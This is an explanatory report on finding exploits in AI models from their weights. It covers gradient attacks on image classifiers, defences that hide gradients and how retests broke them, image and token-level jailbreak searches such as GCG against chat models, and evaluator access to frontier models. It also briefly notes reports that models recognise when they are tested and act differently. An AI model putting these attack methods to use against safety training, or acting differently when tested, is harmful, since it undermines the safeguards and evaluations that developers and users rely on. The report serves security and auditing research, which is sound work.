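# Finding unexpected exploits in AI models from their weights: gradient search, its rivals, and how many exploits there are

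## What access to the weights reveals

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. They can also calculate how changing each part of an input would change the output, adjust the input slightly to move the output the way they want, and repeat. This search often finds an input that makes the model fail in a way nobody had thought to test. For example, a model that reads digits may mistake a clear picture of a three for a seven, or a chatbot may break one of its developer's rules after a string of odd words.

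From here on, "exploit" means any input that makes a model behave against its specification. Researchers usually call an image that does this an adversarial example. A prompt that lets a user get around the developer's rules is a jailbreak, and text planted in a document or web page to make a model act against its user's wishes is a prompt injection.

### From input to output

Suppose a toy network uses two pixels to classify a handwritten digit as a three or a seven. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, and the two pixels in this image have values of 0.6 and 0.5. The network has two units in the middle. The first doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second, which gives 0.7. The second adds the two pixels, which gives 1.1. (If either result were negative, the unit would output zero instead. Without this rule, the whole network would be a single weighted sum.) The last step multiplies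 the first unit's output by 3 and the second's by −2, then adds them to get 2.1 − 2.2 = −0.1. A negative result means three and a positive one means seven, so the network correctly classifies the digit as a three, but the result is close to zero.

The six multipliers (2, −1, 1, 1, 3 and −2) are the weights, and they stay the same for every picture. The values 0.7 and 1.1 are activations, which exist only while the network processes this picture. The final −0.1 is a logit, a raw score that another formula turns into a probability, here 47.5% for a seven. The calculation from pixels to logit is the forward pass.

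A language model does the same thing on a far larger scale. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers of units and outputs one logit for every token it could write next.

Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an answer is. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The toy network gave the correct answer, three, a probability of 52.5%, so its loss is about 0.64. In a language model's first stage of training, the right answer is the token that came next in the text.

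### The backward pass, with the weights held still

The backward pass, or backpropagation, calculates whether raising each weight would raise or lower the loss. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input. For example, the weight of 2 that connects the first pixel to the first middle unit multiplies a pixel of 0.6, and the unit's value is multiplied by 3 in the logit, so a tiny increase in that weight raises the logit by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times that amount. The effect of every other weight is a similar product. Training then nudges all the weights in the directions that reduce the loss and moves on to the next example.

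We can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels. The first pixel affects the logit through both middle units, contributing 3 × 2 = 6 through one and −2 × 1 = −2 through the other, for a total of 4. The total for the second pixel is 3 × (−1) − 2 × 1 = −5. The pair (4, −5) is the input gradient of the logit, and it shows how to change the network's classification from three to seven. Brightening the first pixel by 0.02 and darkening the second by 0.02 raises the logit by 0.08 + 0.10, from −0.1 to 0.08, which is enough to change the classification. Brightening both pixels by 0.02 would have lowered the logit slightly, by 0.02.

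*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes both uses of the backward pass in one notation. The loss is J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for the right answer. Training changes θ to lower J. An attack keeps θ fixed and changes x, either to raise J or, with a wrong answer in place of y, to lower it. The equal-sized steps in the toy example, which use only the sign of each number in the gradient, are the paper's fast gradient sign method. The searcher can also choose the loss. Against a chatbot, it could be minus the logarithm of the probability that the reply begins with the word "banana".

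One backward pass computes the whole gradient, however long the input. Someone who could see only the scores would have to estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 784 extra queries for a small 28 × 28 image and must be repeated after each step of the search.

The gradient is a local guide, though, and sometimes a poor one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, wrote out the input gradient for a network with a single middle layer:

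∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ

Here g is the output, between 0 and 1, xᵢ is one part of the input, δₖ is the activation of middle unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight leading into that unit from xᵢ, and wₖ is the weight leading out of it. At its core, the sum is the same as in the toy calculation, with each unit's weight in multiplied by its weight out and the results added. The other factors come from an S-shaped function that squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The factor g(1 − g) is a quarter when the output is 0.5 and about a thousandth when it is 0.999. When a network is very confident, with g close to 0 or 1, its output is nearly flat and the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues ran into flat regions when they attacked a neural network that sorted harmful files from harmless ones. Plain gradient descent stalled after a few steps for most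 files, and they had to add a second term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files. Using the logit instead of g removes the factor g(1 − g), but not the factors inside the sum.

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. For inputs that change only in whole steps, the same paper suggested picking the allowed change that best aligns with the gradient. Searches on language models are built around more elaborate versions of this method.

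### Changing the input and changing the model

Anyone with the weights can also change them. A few rounds of further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo much of what a developer did to make a model behave. This is different from finding an exploit, although both need the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning separately from gradient-based attacks in its account of what each kind of access lets an auditor do.

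The separation matters because a fine-tuned model is a different function. Its failures are evidence of what the original could become if someone fine-tuned it. An exploit works on the model as it stands, so once someone has found it, anyone who can submit an input can use it, even without the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate case, the latent space attack, in which the attacker leaves the weights alone but overwrites some activations partway through the forward pass. This doesn't count as an exploit here either, because there may be no input that would produce those activations.

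What counts as a failure depends on the specification, and some specifications are more exact than others. A digit reader should name the digit, but a chatbot has pages of rules, and two people can disagree about whether a reply breaks them. Counts of exploits in language models are therefore inexact too.

### The 2013 results, and two ways of being unanticipated

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on fooling trained classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up weighted word counts, while keeping the message readable. Gradient search against nonlinear models, including neural networks, followed in 2013. Biggio and colleagues, working on computer security, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues, working on image recognition, published it independently that year.

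Biggio and colleagues framed the problem as finding the input x that minimizes the classifier's score g(x) while differing from a starting input x⁰ by no more than a fixed distance, called the perturbation budget. Later work has mostly kept this form. Szegedy and colleagues solved a similar problem for photographs and found changes too slight for the human eye to detect.

The two papers illustrate two different things people mean when they say humans would not anticipate an exploit. In one sense, the input looks unchanged to a person, or the part that makes the exploit work looks like noise. Szegedy's photographs are the standard example. Goodfellow and colleagues give another, using a very simple model that tells threes from sevens. They added a pattern computed from the model's weights to each image, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At that strength the pattern is easy to see,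 and people still read the digits without trouble. But Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the pattern doesn't look related to the difference between a three and a seven.

In the other sense, the input is meaningful but lies where nobody would look. Biggio and colleagues studied classifiers that flagged malicious PDF files by counting about a hundred structural keywords, the labels inside a file that mark what kind of object comes next. Their simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to change the verdict. All the keywords ordinarily appear in legitimate documents, and an analyst would have understood each addition. The surprise was that so few could outweigh everything else in the file. The weights made this easy to explain, because the search mostly kept adding the keyword with the largest weight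 until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next largest.

The kind of exploit a search finds depends partly on its objective. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the same paper turned a three into a "seven" using two different objectives. When the objective was only the classifier's score, the result only weakly resembled a seven. When it included the extra term that rewards similarity to real sevens, the result was a visible blend of the two digits that might well have confused a person too.

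This distinction affects how much access to the weights contributes to finding an exploit. It is hard to imagine anyone writing by hand a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see, but a patient person might stumble on a meaningful exploit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that skilled humans routinely find attacks on language models that automated searches miss. Calling an exploit unanticipated is partly a claim about people, so it needs evidence about what people would have found.

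### Three levels of access

In their tests of defences for language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. The table shows the kinds of search each level allows, based on the list in Casper and colleagues. Each level also allows everything in the rows below it.

| Level of access | What the searcher gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture, the weights, the internal states, and gradients of any internal or output value | Gradient search; study of the model's internal features |
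| Black-box with scores | A logit or probability for every possible label or token | Searches that follow changes in the scores |
| Black-box, outputs only | The final label or text | Attempts by hand; trial-and-error search; exploits carried over from another model |

Casper and colleagues call access to probabilities "grey-box", whereas Nasr and colleagues treat it as a form of black-box access, as this report does. Biggio and Roli note that even an attacker with the least access knows something about the model. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals and can train a substitute on similar pictures.

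They also explain why white-box tests are worth running on a model that outsiders can reach only through a website. Testing against an attacker who knows everything about the model gives a worst-case estimate of how far its performance can fall. In practice it is only an estimate, because the search may stall, as the one on PDF files did.

### Who has white-box access in late 2026

Developers have access to the weights of their own models, and anyone can get the weights of many others. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights released for anyone to download and run, and lists a steady line of such releases, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Claude and GPT are available only through their developers' interfaces. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc,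 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Researchers with enough hardware can therefore do white-box work on models close to the frontier. A trillion weights fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each, and a backward pass also needs memory for the activations.

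Outside evaluators of closed models have less access. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited", though it cited testing by the American and British government institutes as examples of deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for more access because sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover such a vast space of inputs. In May, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, gave another reason. It argued that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes their outputs a weaker guide.

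According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. In October, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, that level of access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's part is a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, 2026, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*). Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,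 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but agreed that it did not give evaluators employee-level access.

Employee-level access does not necessarily include white-box access. An evaluator may work on site, read training records and watch internal deployments but be unable to compute gradients. A developer could allow gradient search without handing over the weights by granting what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets the evaluator run any computation on the model, including gradients, but not copy its parameters.

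## Gradient search on images

Images suit gradient search because they have many pixels, and each pixel's brightness can change by amounts too small to see. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest change a file can record is 1/255.

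A perturbation budget needs some measure of how big a change is. The most common measure is the largest change to any single value (L∞). Others are the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2) and the number of pixels altered (L0). Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

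### One step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changed the toy network's answer earlier, sets an L∞ budget of ε and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the input gradient of the loss, and the sign function turns each number in it into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by ε. To aim for a particular wrong answer, the searcher uses the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

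The search can discard the sizes of the gradient's numbers and keep only their signs because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less doesn't let another change more. If the output is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the best possible change is to move every value as far as the budget allows in whichever direction helps.

Suppose a linear score reads all 150,528 values and gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Each value may move by 1/255. One helpful move shifts the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, which is negligible. Moving every value with the sign of its weight shifts it by

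150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a logit, that is enough to raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%.

Now suppose someone moves every value by the same amount but tosses a coin for each direction. About half the moves help, half hurt, and they nearly cancel. The sum of n random steps typically ends up about √n steps from zero. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the typical shift is

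388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

This is 388 times smaller than the shift from the gradient, and it would change a 5% probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Trying more random patterns would almost never find the change that one backward pass gives. A random pattern would have to get 55% of the directions right to produce even a tenth of the gradient's shift, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10³²⁶. A person working by hand does no better without some way to guess the signs of the weights. Larger, visible edits don't help much either, because turning one value from fully dark to fully bright shifts the score by only 0.01. Matching the invisible change would take about 590 such edits, all in the right direction.

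The comparison is with blind trial, however, and not with the slower value-by-value search open to someone who can read the exact score.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalized the argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. Choosing the signs at random shifts it by roughly εm√n, so the gradient's shift is about √n times larger, whatever the size of the weights. For a 28 × 28 picture of a digit, that ratio is 28, and it doubles whenever the image's width and height double.

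### How far a network behaves like a weighted sum

A single gradient step still causes many errors in a neural network, even though the network is not a weighted sum. With a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.1, they made another misclassify 87% of small colour photographs. They also trained the digit network on images with random noise, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, but it still misclassified 86.2% of the exploits. Training on random directions gave little protection against a step in the gradient's direction, as the arithmetic would predict.

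Carlini and Wagner checked the straight-line assumption more directly. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they moved gradually from the original image to an exploit and recorded the logit of the wrong label along the way. That logit rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear account is false. Many image networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, where some unit switches on or off. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its exploit would lie on the same flat piece. The paper finds that they don't, and that the path towards the exploit crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. But the two findings are compatible, because a line with many small bends can still climb steadily. It is less safe to assume that the gradient at the starting image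 stays accurate all the way.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The error rate after a single gradient step stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. In a linear model, sixteen times the budget would produce sixteen times the shift in the output. The 388-fold example therefore explains why random noise is nearly harmless and a gradient step is not, but it poorly predicts how far a real network's output will move.

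### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and go again. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, L is the loss and α is the step size, which is smaller than the budget ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget, not from the original image.

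For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The random start might put it at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. Because other pixels are changing too, the gradient for this one may change sign after a few rounds. The value then moves down towards 92, a correction that a single-step attack can't make.

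The extra steps matter most against networks trained to resist exploits. Mądry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, cut that to 56.1%. Seven steps of PGD cut it to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The best possible attack could lower accuracy further, so someone who stopped at one step would have overstated the network's resistance by at least ten percentage points.

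Gradient search can get stuck at a local maximum and miss stronger exploits elsewhere. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the endpoints were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so the searches had found many different exploits of about the same strength. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that there might be isolated maxima with higher loss that such methods rarely reach.

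*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a study of the image inputs of open models, still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. Nasr and colleagues write that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break image defences far more effectively than any person could, and that the human's job is to write the code. They describe this as unusual in computer security, where people normally devise the best attacks themselves.

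### Looking for the smallest change

PGD fixes a budget and pushes the loss as high as it can. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 version, it minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The change to the image is δ, and ‖δ‖² is its squared length. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, so f measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit. If a digit reader gives "three" a logit of 4.0 and the target "seven" a logit of 1.5, and the rest are lower, f is 2.5. When κ is zero, f falls to zero once the logit for "seven" matches the highest other logit, and it stays there as "seven" rises further, so the search then only has to shrink the change. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the logit for "seven" is κ above the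 highest other logit. The constant c sets the balance between shrinking the change and lowering f, and the search tries a series of values to find the smallest that works.

Szegedy and colleagues had also traded the size of the change against a loss in 2013, but Carlini and Wagner used a different loss. Earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the minus-logarithm loss from training, which depends on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that the quality of the exploits differed by a factor of three between the best loss and the worst, which was cross-entropy.

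They traced the trouble to flat regions like those that stalled the search on PDF files. The gradient of a probability-based loss averaged about a millionth near a confidently classified image but about a half near the exploit. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the search did little to keep the change small. Logits rise much more evenly, so one value of c can work throughout.

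The attack reached its chosen label for every image tested on three datasets. Measured in L2 and L0, its changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could give a photograph any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of 1/255, as in the worked example.

The advantage was smaller on some measures. For CIFAR-10 photographs with random target labels, the attack needed an average L∞ change of 0.013. A repeated version of the fast gradient sign method needed 0.014 and also always succeeded, while the single-step version succeeded only 51% of the time. On an ordinary network, most of the gain comes from taking many steps. The choice of loss matters more when a defence has distorted the probabilities.

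### Defences that hide the gradient

One such defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, using a modified formula for turning logits into probabilities. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why. The training had made the logits very large. If there are two labels and the right one's logit is higher by 2, the wrong one has a probability of 12%. Multiplying both logits by 50 raises the difference to 100 and lowers that probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The computer then rounds the right label's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. But the scaling doesn't change the network's answer to any image, so every exploit that existed before is still there. Carlini and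 Wagner scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of digits.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) makes the same point with a thought experiment. If a classifier is changed to output only its top label, without probabilities, it no longer has a useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label. But it still misclassifies the same images. An attacker can train a similar model that has a useful gradient, find exploits for that model and try them on the original.

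*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) was the most thorough early test of the problem. It retested the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets set in the original papers. The table shows four of the six. The rows use different datasets and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

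| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Brightness becomes a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Image clean-up by compression, patching and similar steps | Operations with no usable gradient, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | The network sees a different version each time | 32.8% | 0% |
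| PixelDefend | A second network repairs the image through a very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually changes none of the ten digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to guide the search over many steps. A similar substitution worked against PixelDefend, where the gradient through the full calculation would have shrunk to nothing or grown out of control.

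When a defence resizes images at random, a gradient computed for one resizing may be useless for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many resizings. The defence's designers had called an attack on a wider range of random choices "computationally impossible".

Hiding the gradient can even make a network less accurate under attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the retest found only 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. This happened because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the retest did not refute their original claims.

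Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, all of them results that a working gradient search should rule out:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attack without the weights beats one with them.
- Random sampling finds exploits that the gradient misses.
- A much larger budget brings no more success.
- An unlimited budget still doesn't defeat the defence every time.

The last is suspicious because, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn the whole image a uniform grey.

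Researchers then began to treat passing these five checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue against this because some defences hide their gradients and still pass. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might not cover every case. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that no exploit exists, unless the searcher has also tried to work around whatever the defence does to the gradient.

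### How well AI agents break published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can work around image defences. It includes 75 implementations of defences, 51 from researchers' published code and 24 from a teaching course that rewrites defences to be easy to analyse, like exercises in a hacking contest. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

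In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences (21%) and 54% of the contest-style exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences but the most exercises (75%). The final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, includes newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%.

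The agents worked in stages, and most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before it began searching for exploits. Of the 51 real defences, it got 31 running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. It made the fast gradient sign method work on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. The agents also had trouble with hidden gradients. In one case, an operation had no gradient, so the agent invented one, the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for guiding the search.

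These scores measure software engineering at least as much as they measure the strength of the defences. They also come from models well over a year old, so they probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. Agents have since invented search methods of their own, including some for text models that outperform more than 30 published ones (*Claudini*, 2026).

### Images as a way into language models

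The same applies to language models that accept pictures. A vision network turns the picture into lists of numbers like those the model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. Every step from pixel to output logit is differentiable, so the backward pass can compute gradients for the pixels. Pixels can also be changed gradually, unlike text tokens. If the searcher wants a reply that begins with "banana", the gradient shows which way to change each pixel to make that reply more likely.

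Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) were among the first to demonstrate this, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They applied standard PGD to the image inputs of three open models. A single altered image could make a model comply with many requests it would normally refuse, including kinds the search had not targeted.

They also compared image search with text search on one of the models, MiniGPT-4, which represents an image with the same amount of input as 32 tokens. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible settings, whereas 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations. The larger space would make blind search hopeless, but it helps gradient search because a gradient can combine a very large number of small changes.

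The text search took about 12 times as much computation as an image search with a tight limit on how much the image could change, and still ended with a higher loss. The difference in behaviour was less clear. The rate of toxic replies was 35% without an attack, 54% with the tightly limited image and 55% with the text. Only images with looser limits clearly beat the text, at up to 67%. Qi and colleagues noted that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better text searches might narrow it.

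Qi and colleagues then tried a defence that adds noise to the picture and uses an image generator to restore it. In most settings this brought the rate of toxic replies close to the level without an attack. But they had not tested it on images designed to survive the restoration, and they warned that such an adaptive attack might defeat it. PixelDefend, which also repaired images before classifying them, had looked effective until someone tested it with an adaptive attack.

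## Gradient search on text

Someone searching for an image exploit can brighten a pixel by 1/255 and see whether that helps. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because each position in a prompt holds one token from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The search can only replace one token with another, such as "cat" with "dog", and there are no intermediate steps between them to try.

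The backward pass still computes how a slight shift in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, would change the loss. But almost no shifted embedding matches a real token, so the search has to use information about small shifts to choose among 32,000 tokens whose embeddings are much further away.

As a harmless example, suppose a searcher wants an open model to output ten tokens drawn at random, a sequence that no ordinary prompt would produce. The searcher controls a short string, called a suffix because it usually goes at the end of some other text. The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here the probability that the model gives to the target sequence.

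### One backward pass, 32,000 estimates

A model normally finds a token's embedding by looking up a row in a table. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same result. The vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current token's place and a 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication cancels every row except the current token's. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. The backward pass returns one number for each of the vector's 32,000 entries, including the zeros. Each number measures how the loss would respond to mixing in a little of that token.

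To replace token i with token j, the searcher lowers i's entry from 1 to 0 and raises j's from 0 to 1. If the loss changed in a straight line all the way, the total change would be

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xⱼ − ∂J/∂xᵢ = (eⱼ − eᵢ) · ∇J

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two entries of the one-hot vector, eᵢ and eⱼ are the two tokens' embeddings, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position.

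Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 1), the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (0, −2), so raising the second number slightly lowers the loss, while small changes to the first have no effect. The estimated change in loss from swapping in a nearby token at (1, 2) is −2. For a distant token at (6, 2.5), it is 5 × 0 + 1.5 × (−2) = −3, so the distant token ranks higher. But that estimate implies a loss of −0.5, which is impossible because the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability and so can't be negative.

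The gradient is accurate only near the current token, but a swap jumps all the way to the new one. The distant token also ranks high partly because it is far away. The jump to it is mostly sideways, 73 degrees from the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the gradient doesn't show what a long sideways move will do. *TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes much of the inefficiency of text search to this mixing of direction with distance, and ranks candidates by direction first.

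### From single letters to whole prompts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the one-hot estimate to attack a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changing the "d" in "mood" to a "P" switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

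One forward and one backward pass estimated the effect of every possible letter change. Testing the changes exactly would have taken a forward pass for each one. A single change was often not enough, so the method used beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions and extends each of them. This search fooled the classifier with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. An attacker who made random letter changes without using the weights did much worse. Human readers' median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

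Ebrahimi and colleagues found it harder to fool the classifier by swapping whole words than by changing letters. A misspelt word usually keeps its meaning, but swapping "good" for "bad" changes what a film review says, so the classifier should change its answer. They therefore allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning, and found exploits for just 2% of the reviews.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the text look unchanged. They looked for one short sequence of words that would work when added to the front of every input, using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. Against a film-review classifier, with openly positive and negative words banned, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy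 on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word sequence cut it to 46%, and a ten-word sequence cut it to 13%.

Other triggers made more sense. One set of models was trained to classify whether a second sentence followed from a first. When it did follow, adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89% to 0.03%. Wallace and colleagues traced such triggers to training data in which certain words were strongly associated with certain answers. An analyst who knew about those associations might have guessed "nobody", though it is hard to see how anyone would have guessed "zoning tapping fiennes".

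HotFlip and the trigger search used the gradient estimate to propose swaps, and beam search to correct some of its mistakes. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a systematic check. It picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising tokens for it, runs the model with each one and keeps the best. The method can therefore find a good swap even if the gradient doesn't rank it first, as long as it is on the shortlist.

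Shin and colleagues used gradient search to test how well RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, could already classify sentiment. They searched for words that would make it fill in a blank correctly after a film review. The best prompt put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, and reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for a sensible prompt they had written by hand. One handwritten prompt is a weak test of what people can do, and someone who tried dozens might have closed the gap. Still, the result shows that strings of odd words can improve a model's behaviour as well as spoil it.

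### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most later searches descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built from these parts. Each step works as follows:

1. One forward and one backward pass estimate the effect of every swap at every position.
2. The search shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position.
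3. It draws 512 swaps at random from all the shortlists together.
4. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered prompts, measures the exact loss and keeps the prompt with the lowest.

AutoPrompt picks one position and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG draws the swaps it tests from all positions. This made a large difference when Zou and colleagues used both methods, with the same number of tests, to try to make models output exact strings that their training discouraged. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On the chat version of Llama 2, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

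The arithmetic shows what the gradient saves. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, a prompt has 640,000 possible single swaps. One backward pass ranks them all, and GCG tests 512, or 0.08% of them. Over 500 steps, that comes to

500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations

Testing every swap exactly would take 640,000 evaluations per step, two and a half times as many as GCG's entire run. A run of 500 steps would take 320 million.

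A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so ranking the swaps adds the equivalent of about three evaluations to each step's 512. Nearly all the compute goes to checking the swaps the gradient suggests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that this checking would be unnecessary if the gradient's estimates were perfect. The search could then take the top-ranked swap, and each step would use less than a hundredth of the compute.

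### How noisy the ranking is

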